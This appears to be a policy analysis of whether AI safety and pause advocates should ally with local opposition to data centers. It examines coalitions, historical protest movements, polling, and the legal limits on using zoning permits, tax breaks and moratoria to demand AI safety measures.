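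The declaration is the broadest example of cooperation so far. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that about 90 political, religious and labor leaders met in New Orleans in January 2026, and that nobody knew who else was invited until they arrived. The endorsers listed in *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) include PauseAI, ControlAI, Humans First, the American Federation of Teachers and Bannon. Of the eight groups that coordinate the Stop Data Centers Coalition, only the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network is on the list. The Future of Life Institute has been similarly cautious, reporting the moratorium bill in its newsletter *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* without endorsing it.

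In the poll that accompanied the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 9% disagreed. This measures whether people accept the idea when a pollster presents it. But the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The declaration can attract unions and churches partly because only one of its 33 principles is about banning superintelligence.

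### What happened when safety advocates built a populist group

Humans First tried to do this. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It launched in March with a left-wing coalition under the progressive organizer Alexander McCoy and a right-wing one under Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives this history. Transformer's main funder has also given the center more than $10.5 million, but the article covers Humans First's critics at length.

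The joint organization lasted about a month in public. In April it became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair. The left-wing half began to form a separate organization, and McCoy later left. Joe Allen, a writer close to Bannon who had helped conceive the group and wanted it to stay nonpartisan, left because of the split.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right use different language and work differently. Transformer reports that conservatives friendly to the AI industry were also attacking the group as a front for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Some of those critics had influence with the president. The two explanations fit together, since a group that hoped to influence Trump could not easily share a name with people campaigning against him.

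The new Humans First then turned to data centers. On 18 July it coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). At the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people who liked neither party. Some progressives had worried beforehand about the group's politics, but the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, kept the protest focused on the data center. Apart from Spaziani, the protesters interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

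So people with opposing politics cooperated easily against a shared target, even though their national leaders could not share an organization. The protest also shows how a safety campaign can drift from its original goal. The Center for AI Safety had helped create a group to organize the public around AI safety, but four months after the launch, the group's largest action was about stopping data centers. Kremer still worked on both issues, and lobbied members of Congress on AI safety the same month. It is unknown whether the people who marched in Kenilworth will also take up AI safety.

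### The case for joining the data center fight

Taylor and the environmental organizer Saul Levin wrote a Guardian article answering critics who called local opposition a game of whack-a-mole. Taylor argues in the interview that AI is hard to oppose because it seems to be everywhere and nowhere, while a data center has an address and needs a permit. People who want to resist can meet there, discover that they agree across party lines, and sometimes win. She belongs to a group chat of opponents from 45 states.

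Schneier and Sanders think communities are right to question the bargain they are being offered, but they call the fight over data centers "just a starting point" and suspect that AI companies prefer it to a debate about their wider power. Opponents win most often against speculative projects that might never have been built, and well-financed developers can usually outlast them. Schneier and Sanders would move on to taxing AI computation and limiting money in politics.

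Socialists disagree about whether halting data center construction would create leverage over AI companies. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents a moratorium as the only way to force democratic control over AI. A reply in the same magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut that would not produce that control. The case for a moratorium depends on it hurting companies enough to make them negotiate, but so far local refusals have delayed computing power by only days or weeks.

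PauseAI's experience supports the argument that numbers matter. A member of the European Parliament told the group at a February conference that she agreed with its position but needed more public support to act. Waging Nonviolence reports that Seattle city council members received over 96,000 emails about data centers and unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium. Politicians who privately worry about AI might act sooner if they got that many emails about frontier models.

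But those emails were about data centers, and the people who sent them might not write again about AI models. A reader of Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay against the moratorium, suggested that people may listen to an argument about catastrophic risk if legislation takes their worries about household bills and jobs seriously. The reader compared this with the movement for more housing, in which developers, young renters and some socialists support the same zoning changes despite disliking one another.

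Some organizations have begun to combine the causes. AAUP, the association of American university professors, joined a national nurses' union in endorsing the moratorium bill, citing both local communities and "humanity." Senator Sanders is the most visible link between the causes, and his supporters can hear both demands from him. In September he floated a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The housing comparison is limited here because the housing allies wanted the same zoning change for different reasons, while a construction ban and a superintelligence ban would be separate laws.

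### The case for keeping a distance

As soon as Sanders announced his plan in March, some safety advocates expected the public to see a data center bill as a left-wing environmental measure supported by exaggerated claims about water, whatever he intended. They worried that opponents of AI regulation could then dismiss later safety proposals as more of the same. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks the bill could have this effect but might also prompt Republicans to think harder about AI governance.

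The local fight over data centers is less partisan than this suggests. Most of the places that voted for restrictions in November had backed Trump, and Humans First is as conservative as any group in the debate. The federal bill is more partisan, since no Republican helped introduce it, but a safety group could work with residents in Republican counties without endorsing the bill.

Masley objects that exaggerated environmental claims make people less able to see the risks he fears. Someone who believes that each chatbot answer uses a bottle of water for nothing finds it hard to accept that the same system could be powerful. Advocates who repeat such a claim to win allies also damage their credibility, which they need because their predictions already sound extreme. Masley recalls a panelist asking whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon," years after he had begun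 to worry about AI.

This is a good argument against repeating false claims, but a weaker one against cooperation. Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads bad statistics, and he wants safety groups to talk to opponents of data centers. Many of those opponents' complaints, such as those about secret contracts and tax breaks, do not depend on doubtful figures about water. He also concedes that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill contains both, so he and its supporters disagree mainly about whether the campaign will ever achieve them.

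Leicht thinks getting that far would be worse. A pause could pass only if people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction all voted for it, and safety advocates would be among the weakest members of that coalition. In negotiations, they might get a construction halt without the export ban, or limits on releasing models without limits on using them internally. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power would then move to countries with less democratic control.

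The bill offers some evidence for this, because its approval requirement already exempts models that companies use only internally, even though its drafters had not yet had to bargain for votes. PauseAI agrees with Leicht that one country pausing alone is not a long-term solution, which is why it calls for a treaty. They disagree about whether a public movement makes a treaty more likely. The bill was also so far from passing that a badly negotiated version was unlikely to become law. It was more likely to affect how politicians saw other proposals.

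### Do radical demands help moderates?

Leicht doubts that the moratorium could help milder proposals through a radical flank effect, because the effect depends on moderates who share the movement's goals but propose gentler means. Democratic moderates such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the moratorium within hours. They could use their opposition as easy proof that they were not against technology.

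Research on other movements partly supports Leicht. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations rose in the 1960s as more radical Black groups became prominent. Donors who feared the radicals could give to moderate groups that were already established. This fits Leicht's condition, though donations rose for many reasons in that decade.

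Experiments can isolate the effect better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate movement. Participants supported the same moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one, and it seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics such as property destruction produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. Sanders' bill has a radical agenda, but introducing a bill is a conventional tactic, so these results give little reason to expect it to help moderates.

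A study of the climate movement points the other way. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analyzed news coverage from 2011 to 2015, when activists were urging universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. This was a radical demand, pursued mostly by lawful means. As it spread, ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, received more attention. But the study compares coverage over time, and other events in those years also put climate policy in the news, which may explain some of the increase.

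Leicht's prediction about moderates has held up poorly. By December, members of Congress from both parties had proposed checks on frontier models that were much milder than a construction moratorium. He may still be right that the moratorium did not help moderates, since none of the sponsors credited it. The effect also depends on the public seeing radicals and moderates as parts of one movement, and voters who see data centers as an electricity issue may never compare a moratorium with an audit rule.

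### Suburbs and physicists against the Sentinel missiles

An alliance between people worried about a site and people worried about a technology once helped change national policy. In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to protect American cities from a small Chinese missile attack. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in *Scientific American* that an attacker could defeat such defenses cheaply, for example with decoys. Critics also feared the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. Congress funded the system anyway.

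Then the Army began choosing sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, told their neighbors that nuclear warheads would be stored nearby. Residents who had never followed the strategic debate objected to losing land, falling property values and a possible accident. More than 1,000 people came to a hostile meeting with the Army in Reading, Massachusetts, in January 1969. About a week later the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work for a review.

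In March President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. This addressed the suburbs' complaint by moving the missiles to places with few neighbors, much as a developer might move a data center. The scientists still objected, and senators were now listening to them. In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie.

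In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. They cut the limit to one in 1974. The treaty was durable by the standards of arms control, lasting until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The protests deserve some credit for the treaty, but not most of it. President Johnson's administration began seeking limits on missile defenses in 1967, before the Army reached the suburbs, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger believed that Safeguard's survival in Congress gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. If they were right, a complete victory for the protesters might have made the treaty harder to get. But the protests had made defending American cities politically very difficult, so Nixon gave up little by promising not to. The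 protests also turned a technical dispute into one that senators had to take a position on.

Two features of the alliance against Sentinel would be hard to reproduce with data centers. Moving the missiles changed the system's purpose, since short-range interceptors in North Dakota could not protect Boston, whereas a company that moves a data center can still train the same model. Sentinel was also a single federal program that one official could suspend nationwide.

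The physicists did face a version of Masley's problem. The argument that drew crowds was the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, which was very unlikely and was not their main reason for opposing the missiles.

### Splits over tactics and the effect of violence

People can fall out even when they make the same demand, as members of the Clamshell Alliance did. Opponents of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire formed the alliance in 1976, committed themselves to nonviolence and made decisions by consensus. In the spring of 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the construction site and held many of them in armories for nearly two weeks. The publicity inspired similar groups around the country.

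The alliance planned a larger occupation for June 1978. The state offered part of the site for a legal rally instead, and the alliance's leaders accepted, partly because members who lived nearby feared a confrontation would turn their neighbors against them. About 20,000 people came. But activists who wanted to occupy the site, many of them from Boston, felt the leaders had abandoned consensus. Some formed a separate group that tried to break through the fence in October 1979, but police drove them back, and the alliance never recovered its earlier strength.

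An alliance over AI could break at the same point, when a government or company makes an offer that local members can accept and national activists can't. Separate organizations that cooperate on individual votes or protests would be less vulnerable to such a split than the Clamshell Alliance was, because each could accept a deal without the others' consent.

Violence is a more immediate danger. In the spring of 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had written about the threat AI poses to humanity, so pause advocates can't assume that the risk of violence comes only from angrier allies in the wider anti-AI movement.

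The companies' supporters already describe opponents as extremists. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the industry-funded network Leading the Future, compared Kremer with the man who led the storming of the Bastille. Food & Water Watch complains of reports that link the opposition with the Chinese Communist Party. An attack makes such portrayals easier to believe, even if the groups being portrayed had nothing to do with it.

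PauseAI has responded by limiting its alliances. It refuses to work with groups it expects to foster violence, promises to disown any that advocate it, and avoids general anti-AI campaigning. It fears that a link to violence could destroy its legitimacy if it reacted too slowly. No large alliance is known to have broken up over the attack, mostly because few formal alliances existed.

In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, moderate groups gained support when others used radical tactics, which might suggest that PauseAI is too cautious. But participants were reading about a movement, not deciding whether to join one. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied mass nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that sought aims such as overthrowing a government. They found that fewer people took part when armed groups were fighting for the same cause, which made success less likely. Those campaigns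 differ greatly from a zoning dispute, but the people an alliance most needs, such as retirees at a county hearing, are probably also the first to stay home if they expect trouble.

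## Could permits and moratoria be used to demand AI safety measures?

Pause advocates who join residents at a county hearing need to ask for something the county can grant. A county can require quieter cooling fans, but its power over the AI models a data center runs is much more doubtful and seems untested. No American town, county or utility commission appears to have asked a data center developer for model testing, AI incident reports or protection of model weights in return for approval.

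In January 2025 President Biden ordered the defense and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centers, on terms that required companies to meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any company had built on those terms. The federal government could set them because it owned the land and employed people who could test models, but a county usually doesn't own the site or employ such people.

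### Conditions on a zoning permit

A local government can attach conditions to a data center only when it can also refuse it. Where zoning allows data centers "by right," a developer that meets the written standards gets its permit, and officials can't demand more. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows them by right in some industrial and commercial zones. Harrisonburg, also in Virginia, now requires a special use permit, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025). That permit lets officials review each project and approve it with conditions.

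Those conditions usually concern things like water. For example, AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* recommends that counties require an approved water usage plan. Officials can revoke a conditional permit if the owner breaks its terms. Revocation is a more serious threat than the $1,000 fine for violating the data center ordinance in Benton County, Arkansas, which AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* criticizes as too small.

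Zoning is poorly suited to regulating model testing. The American Planning Association explains that zoning rules sort data centers by floor area, energy or water demand and other land use characteristics. By those measures, a building that trains a frontier model can look the same as one that stores photographs. State law also limits what a zoning board may regulate. New York's highest court held in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988) that a board can't use a condition to control the details of how a business operates, as opposed to how it uses the land. Testing an AI model is almost entirely a matter of how the business operates.

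The Constitution adds a limit when a government demands land or money. The Supreme Court developed it in four cases:

- In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The state's worry was that the house would block the view from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus," or real connection, between that problem and the demand.
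- In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city wanted part of a store owner's land for flood control and a bicycle path. The connection was real, but the Court also required the demand to be roughly proportional to the project's effects.
- In *Koontz* (2013), the Court applied the same test to demands for money, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) explains. It also held that a government can't refuse a permit because the applicant rejected an unlawful demand.
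- The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) concerned a traffic fee of about $24,000 that a California county charged a man who wanted to build a home. State courts had exempted the fee from the test because legislators had set it for everyone. The justices unanimously rejected that exemption, but left open how closely a standard fee has to match each project.

A county that demanded $10 million for AI safety research would fail this test, because the project doesn't create a local need for that research. A requirement to evaluate models takes neither land nor money, so a court might not apply the test at all, and state zoning law would then be the main obstacle. The county could face a constitutional problem again if it demanded confidential evaluation results, since the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property.

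Counties therefore have more power to refuse a project than to demand concessions for approving it. A board can often reject a rezoning because of traffic or the character of the area, but it gets into legal trouble if the record shows that it rejected the rezoning because the developer wouldn't pay for something unrelated.

Permits are also hard to use this way because the applicant is often a real estate company that doesn't develop AI. NorthPoint, which wants to build a data center for Amazon in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, couldn't promise how Amazon's customers would test their models. A town council would also struggle to judge the results. New Mexico had a federally funded team of scientists to help with a similar problem at WIPP, a nuclear waste repository, but few counties could get one. A county could instead ask for proof that the tenant had passed an independent audit of the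 kind Illinois will require. The county would need no expertise to do this, but it would get only what some companies already owe a state.

California has closed off even this option through SB 53's override of local rules on catastrophic risk.

### Agreements that a developer signs

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises benefits to a local government or a group of local organizations. In return, the organizations usually promise to support the project or at least not to fight it. Two-thirds of voters in the Rainey Center poll would require these agreements before construction begins.

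An AI safety clause would be easiest to include here, because the parties can agree to almost anything lawful. But the model developer would have to sign, and someone would have to check that it complied. If the county withheld a permit until the developer signed, a court might treat any payment as the county's own demand and apply the *Nollan* test.

The benefits so far have been local. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan. Meta paid $50,000 bonuses to teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. *Kline data developer to pay $15.5M in Schuylkill* (Parker, 2026) reports that a developer agreed in November to contribute $15.5 million in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, partly for nonprofits and farmland preservation.

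Such a bargain can end both the dispute and the pressure on the company. Organizations that have promised not to fight a project can't later oppose it to demand a safety law. Residents who got a lower noise limit also have less reason to attend the next hearing, and a pause advocate who helped them negotiate would lose those allies when they signed.

### Environmental review and electricity terms

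California, New York and some other states require agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. California and New York also require agencies to reduce serious effects where they reasonably can. The studies usually cover air, water, noise, traffic and energy.

A 1983 Supreme Court decision, *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, makes it difficult to argue that a catastrophe caused by an AI model is an environmental effect of the data center where it was trained. Neighbors of Three Mile Island wanted federal regulators to consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor there. The Court unanimously refused, because federal environmental review law covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and fear of an accident was too remote. Unlike fear, an AI disaster could do physical damage, but it would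 depend on the later choices of developers and users, perhaps with a model that nobody had designed at the time of the review. State courts can read their own laws more broadly. New York officials could try a broader reading, since the governor's permit pause directs them to identify possible rules for data centers, but the RAISE Act is a much more direct way to require AI safety measures.

Utility commissions set the terms on which large customers get electricity. In 2025 Ohio's commission required new data centers above 25 megawatts in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Florida's SB 484, in force since July 2026, directs the state's commission to act on electricity terms for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Florida zoning and land use for AI data centers*, an unsigned article on the Compute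 Law Blog.

Utility commissions generally have to treat similar customers alike unless they cost different amounts to serve. A frontier developer and a film streaming company with the same demand cost about the same to serve, so a commission would have trouble charging the developer more for skipping safety tests. Texas does require large new customers to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power, which resembles an off switch for AI, but the operator can use it only in a grid emergency.

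### Tax breaks

Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and many counties reduce property taxes for data centers. Legislatures have far more freedom to set conditions on these tax breaks than zoning boards have with permits, because no company is entitled to a tax break. Legislatures already require companies to invest a minimum amount or create jobs to qualify. They could also require an independent safety audit of any frontier developer using the data center.

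If a 500-megawatt campus held $15 billion of equipment, a 6% sales tax exemption would be worth $900 million, or 900 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Tying the exemption to model safety would work only if companies wanted the state's sites more than sites in states without that condition. It would also commit the state to subsidizing data centers, which is unpopular. No state appears to have tied a data center tax break to model safety, and governors who respond to local anger have mostly moved to withdraw the tax breaks.

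### A halt that ends when a safety law passes

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt data center construction until Congress passed AI laws. States have an older model in California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until there is a federal solution for their waste. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on economic grounds in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983). A state that stopped data centers until Congress regulated frontier models could cite this ruling, particularly if it also cited power costs as a reason.

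But California's ban on new reactors has lasted 50 years, and the federal government still has no place to put the waste. Other states could keep building reactors, so the ban did not force Congress to solve the waste problem. A state would have a better chance of getting AI safety measures if it tied a halt on data centers to its own safety law. Companies that wanted sites there would then have a reason to support the law, and the same legislature could pass it and lift the halt.

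A town has much less legal freedom to use a moratorium to demand AI safety measures. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners, but it suggested that courts should be skeptical of any moratorium longer than a year. Towns usually defend a pause as time to write new rules. Hazle Township's supervisors, for example, adopted a six-month pause in June 2026 to update their zoning, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026). A town that waited for Congress would have no end date and no zoning work to justify the delay. In Virginia even a short pause may be illegal because state law requires local governments to decide each application on its own facts, according to the Compute Law Blog's *Virginia siting rules and local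 moratoriums for AI data centers*. If that is right, developers could challenge the pause that Loudoun County's board approved in September.

Congress remains the most plausible place to trade the end of a moratorium for a safety law. Brookings reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. He is likely to become chair in January and could then hold a hearing on a bill that makes this trade, which the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill never got.

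### A county's demands on a 500-megawatt project

Suppose a real estate developer wants to build a 500-megawatt campus and lease it to an AI company. The project needs a special use permit, so the county can negotiate, and it makes seven demands.

| County's demand | Can the developer refuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limits and an approved water plan | Not if it wants the permit | Both concern direct local effects |
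| $12 million for a fire station | Yes, most of it | If the campus creates a quarter of the need for the station, the county can justify about $3 million |
| $15.5 million for farmland and nonprofits | Yes, except any part that matches farmland the project uses up | The rest has no link to the project's effects |
| A guarantee that other customers' power bills won't rise | Yes | The utility commission decides this, and under Ohio's terms would charge for at least 425 megawatts |
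| Guards, visitor checks and a plan with the local police | Probably not | Expensive equipment can attract thieves, which is a local problem |
| Safety tests of the tenant's models | Yes | Testing isn't a use of land, and the developer doesn't control the tenant's models |
| $10 million for AI safety research | Yes | No local effect matches it |

Of the county's measures, guards and visitor checks come closest to addressing AI safety. They would make it harder for someone to walk out with a drive containing model weights, but would do nothing about a hacker abroad or a dishonest employee with legitimate access.

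The developer may still accept demands it could defeat in court. In 2025 Oracle reportedly agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for about $300 billion over five years, or about $13 million per megawatt per year. At that price, a 500-megawatt campus would bring in about $18 million a day. Fighting the $15.5 million contribution in court for six months would cost the developer far more in postponed income than paying it. This may be why companies readily offer recreation centers and animal shelters.

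The county could try to use the same time pressure to get a safety clause in the lease. The AI company would promise to obey state safety laws and let the county close the campus for a day if a court found a violation. A one-day closure would cost the company much more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. But that risk would give the company a strong reason to choose another county, and the first county would then lose the tax revenue.

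### Money and support for a waste site

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers asked the same people to suppose that the Swiss parliament had offered every resident a yearly payment of about $2,200 to $6,500, support fell to about 25%. The size of the payment made little difference, and when the researchers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind.

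Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published the result in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They argued that many residents had seen accepting the waste as a duty to the country, and that payment made it a transaction instead. They also checked whether people had taken the payment as a sign of greater danger, and only about 6% had.

The survey is limited because it covered a hypothetical offer in one small village, and asking the same people twice may have made the payment look like a bribe. In 1994 the village voted to accept the site with compensation on offer, but voters in the wider canton blocked it the next year. The duty explanation also applies poorly to data centers, because Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, while few people feel obliged to host a data center for a company like Amazon.

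Other research is mixed on whether payments reduce opposition to nuclear waste sites. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* and found that annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to Yucca Mountain. Trust in the Department of Energy and perceived risk to future generations mattered more, so they suggested strict federal standards and local control over the repository. But *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), a randomized experiment, found that economic incentives could help. In a later Swiss poll, 71% agreed that the host region should get a reward that wasn't excessive (gfs.bern, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*).

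In Hazle Township, NorthPoint raised its offer from a $30 million fund in May to a $165 million package, Times Leader reports. The package includes $45 million for 4,500 households, or $10,000 each, payable once the first building is in service. Some residents called it a bribe. One retired teacher told AFP that the check was "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his home could lose in value (eNCA, *'I call it a bribe'*, 2026). People in neighboring Sugarloaf Township, who are fighting a power line probably meant for the project, would get nothing.

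National surveys disagree about how common this reaction is. Most of the 2,500 registered voters in an October poll said no one-time cash payment would get them to accept a data center nearby, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). The June survey by the UVA National Security Institute found a median price of support of $10,000. Heatmap offered "no amount" as an answer, while the institute described a tax rebate negotiated with the local government, which may have sounded less like a bribe. Opposition had also grown between the two surveys.

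### Promises to pay for power

Companies have also tried to answer the complaint about electricity bills. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates high enough to cover its data centers' power costs, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. The largest technology companies signed the president's nonbinding Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. In July almost 200 more companies and utilities joined, along with nearly half the nation's governors, all Republicans (Guillén, Wittenberg and Acharya, 2026, *Amid rising energy costs, Trump pushes data centers to pay more*).

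The share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July and 50% in October, according to Politico's polling (Politico's *Poll* (2026) has the latest figure). We can't tell whether the promises slowed the rise, but they didn't reverse it.

Polls are more favorable to the companies when they describe a firm commitment. In October, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that companies could soften support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay for power and reduce local environmental damage. Trust probably explains the difference, because only 15% of voters in the Rainey Center's poll thought the voluntary pledge was sufficient. BAAJA's mandatory charges will be a better test. If electricity bills stop rising and opposition falls, the companies will face less pressure before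 Congress has passed any law on frontier models.

### Would safety rules win acceptance?

One poll suggests that some voters would accept a local data center in exchange for AI safety rules. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies and polls on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it if it came with no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

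A 19-point drop in opposition is more than Gallup's open question would suggest, but this pollster brought up AI rules itself, as Verasight did in its list. Few people would oppose "guardrails", which respondents could also take to mean protection for children or jobs. If opposition fell even half as much in practice, AI companies would have a selfish reason to accept a safety law, because the law would help them find sites for their data centers. Congress or a state legislature could offer that trade, but a county can't.
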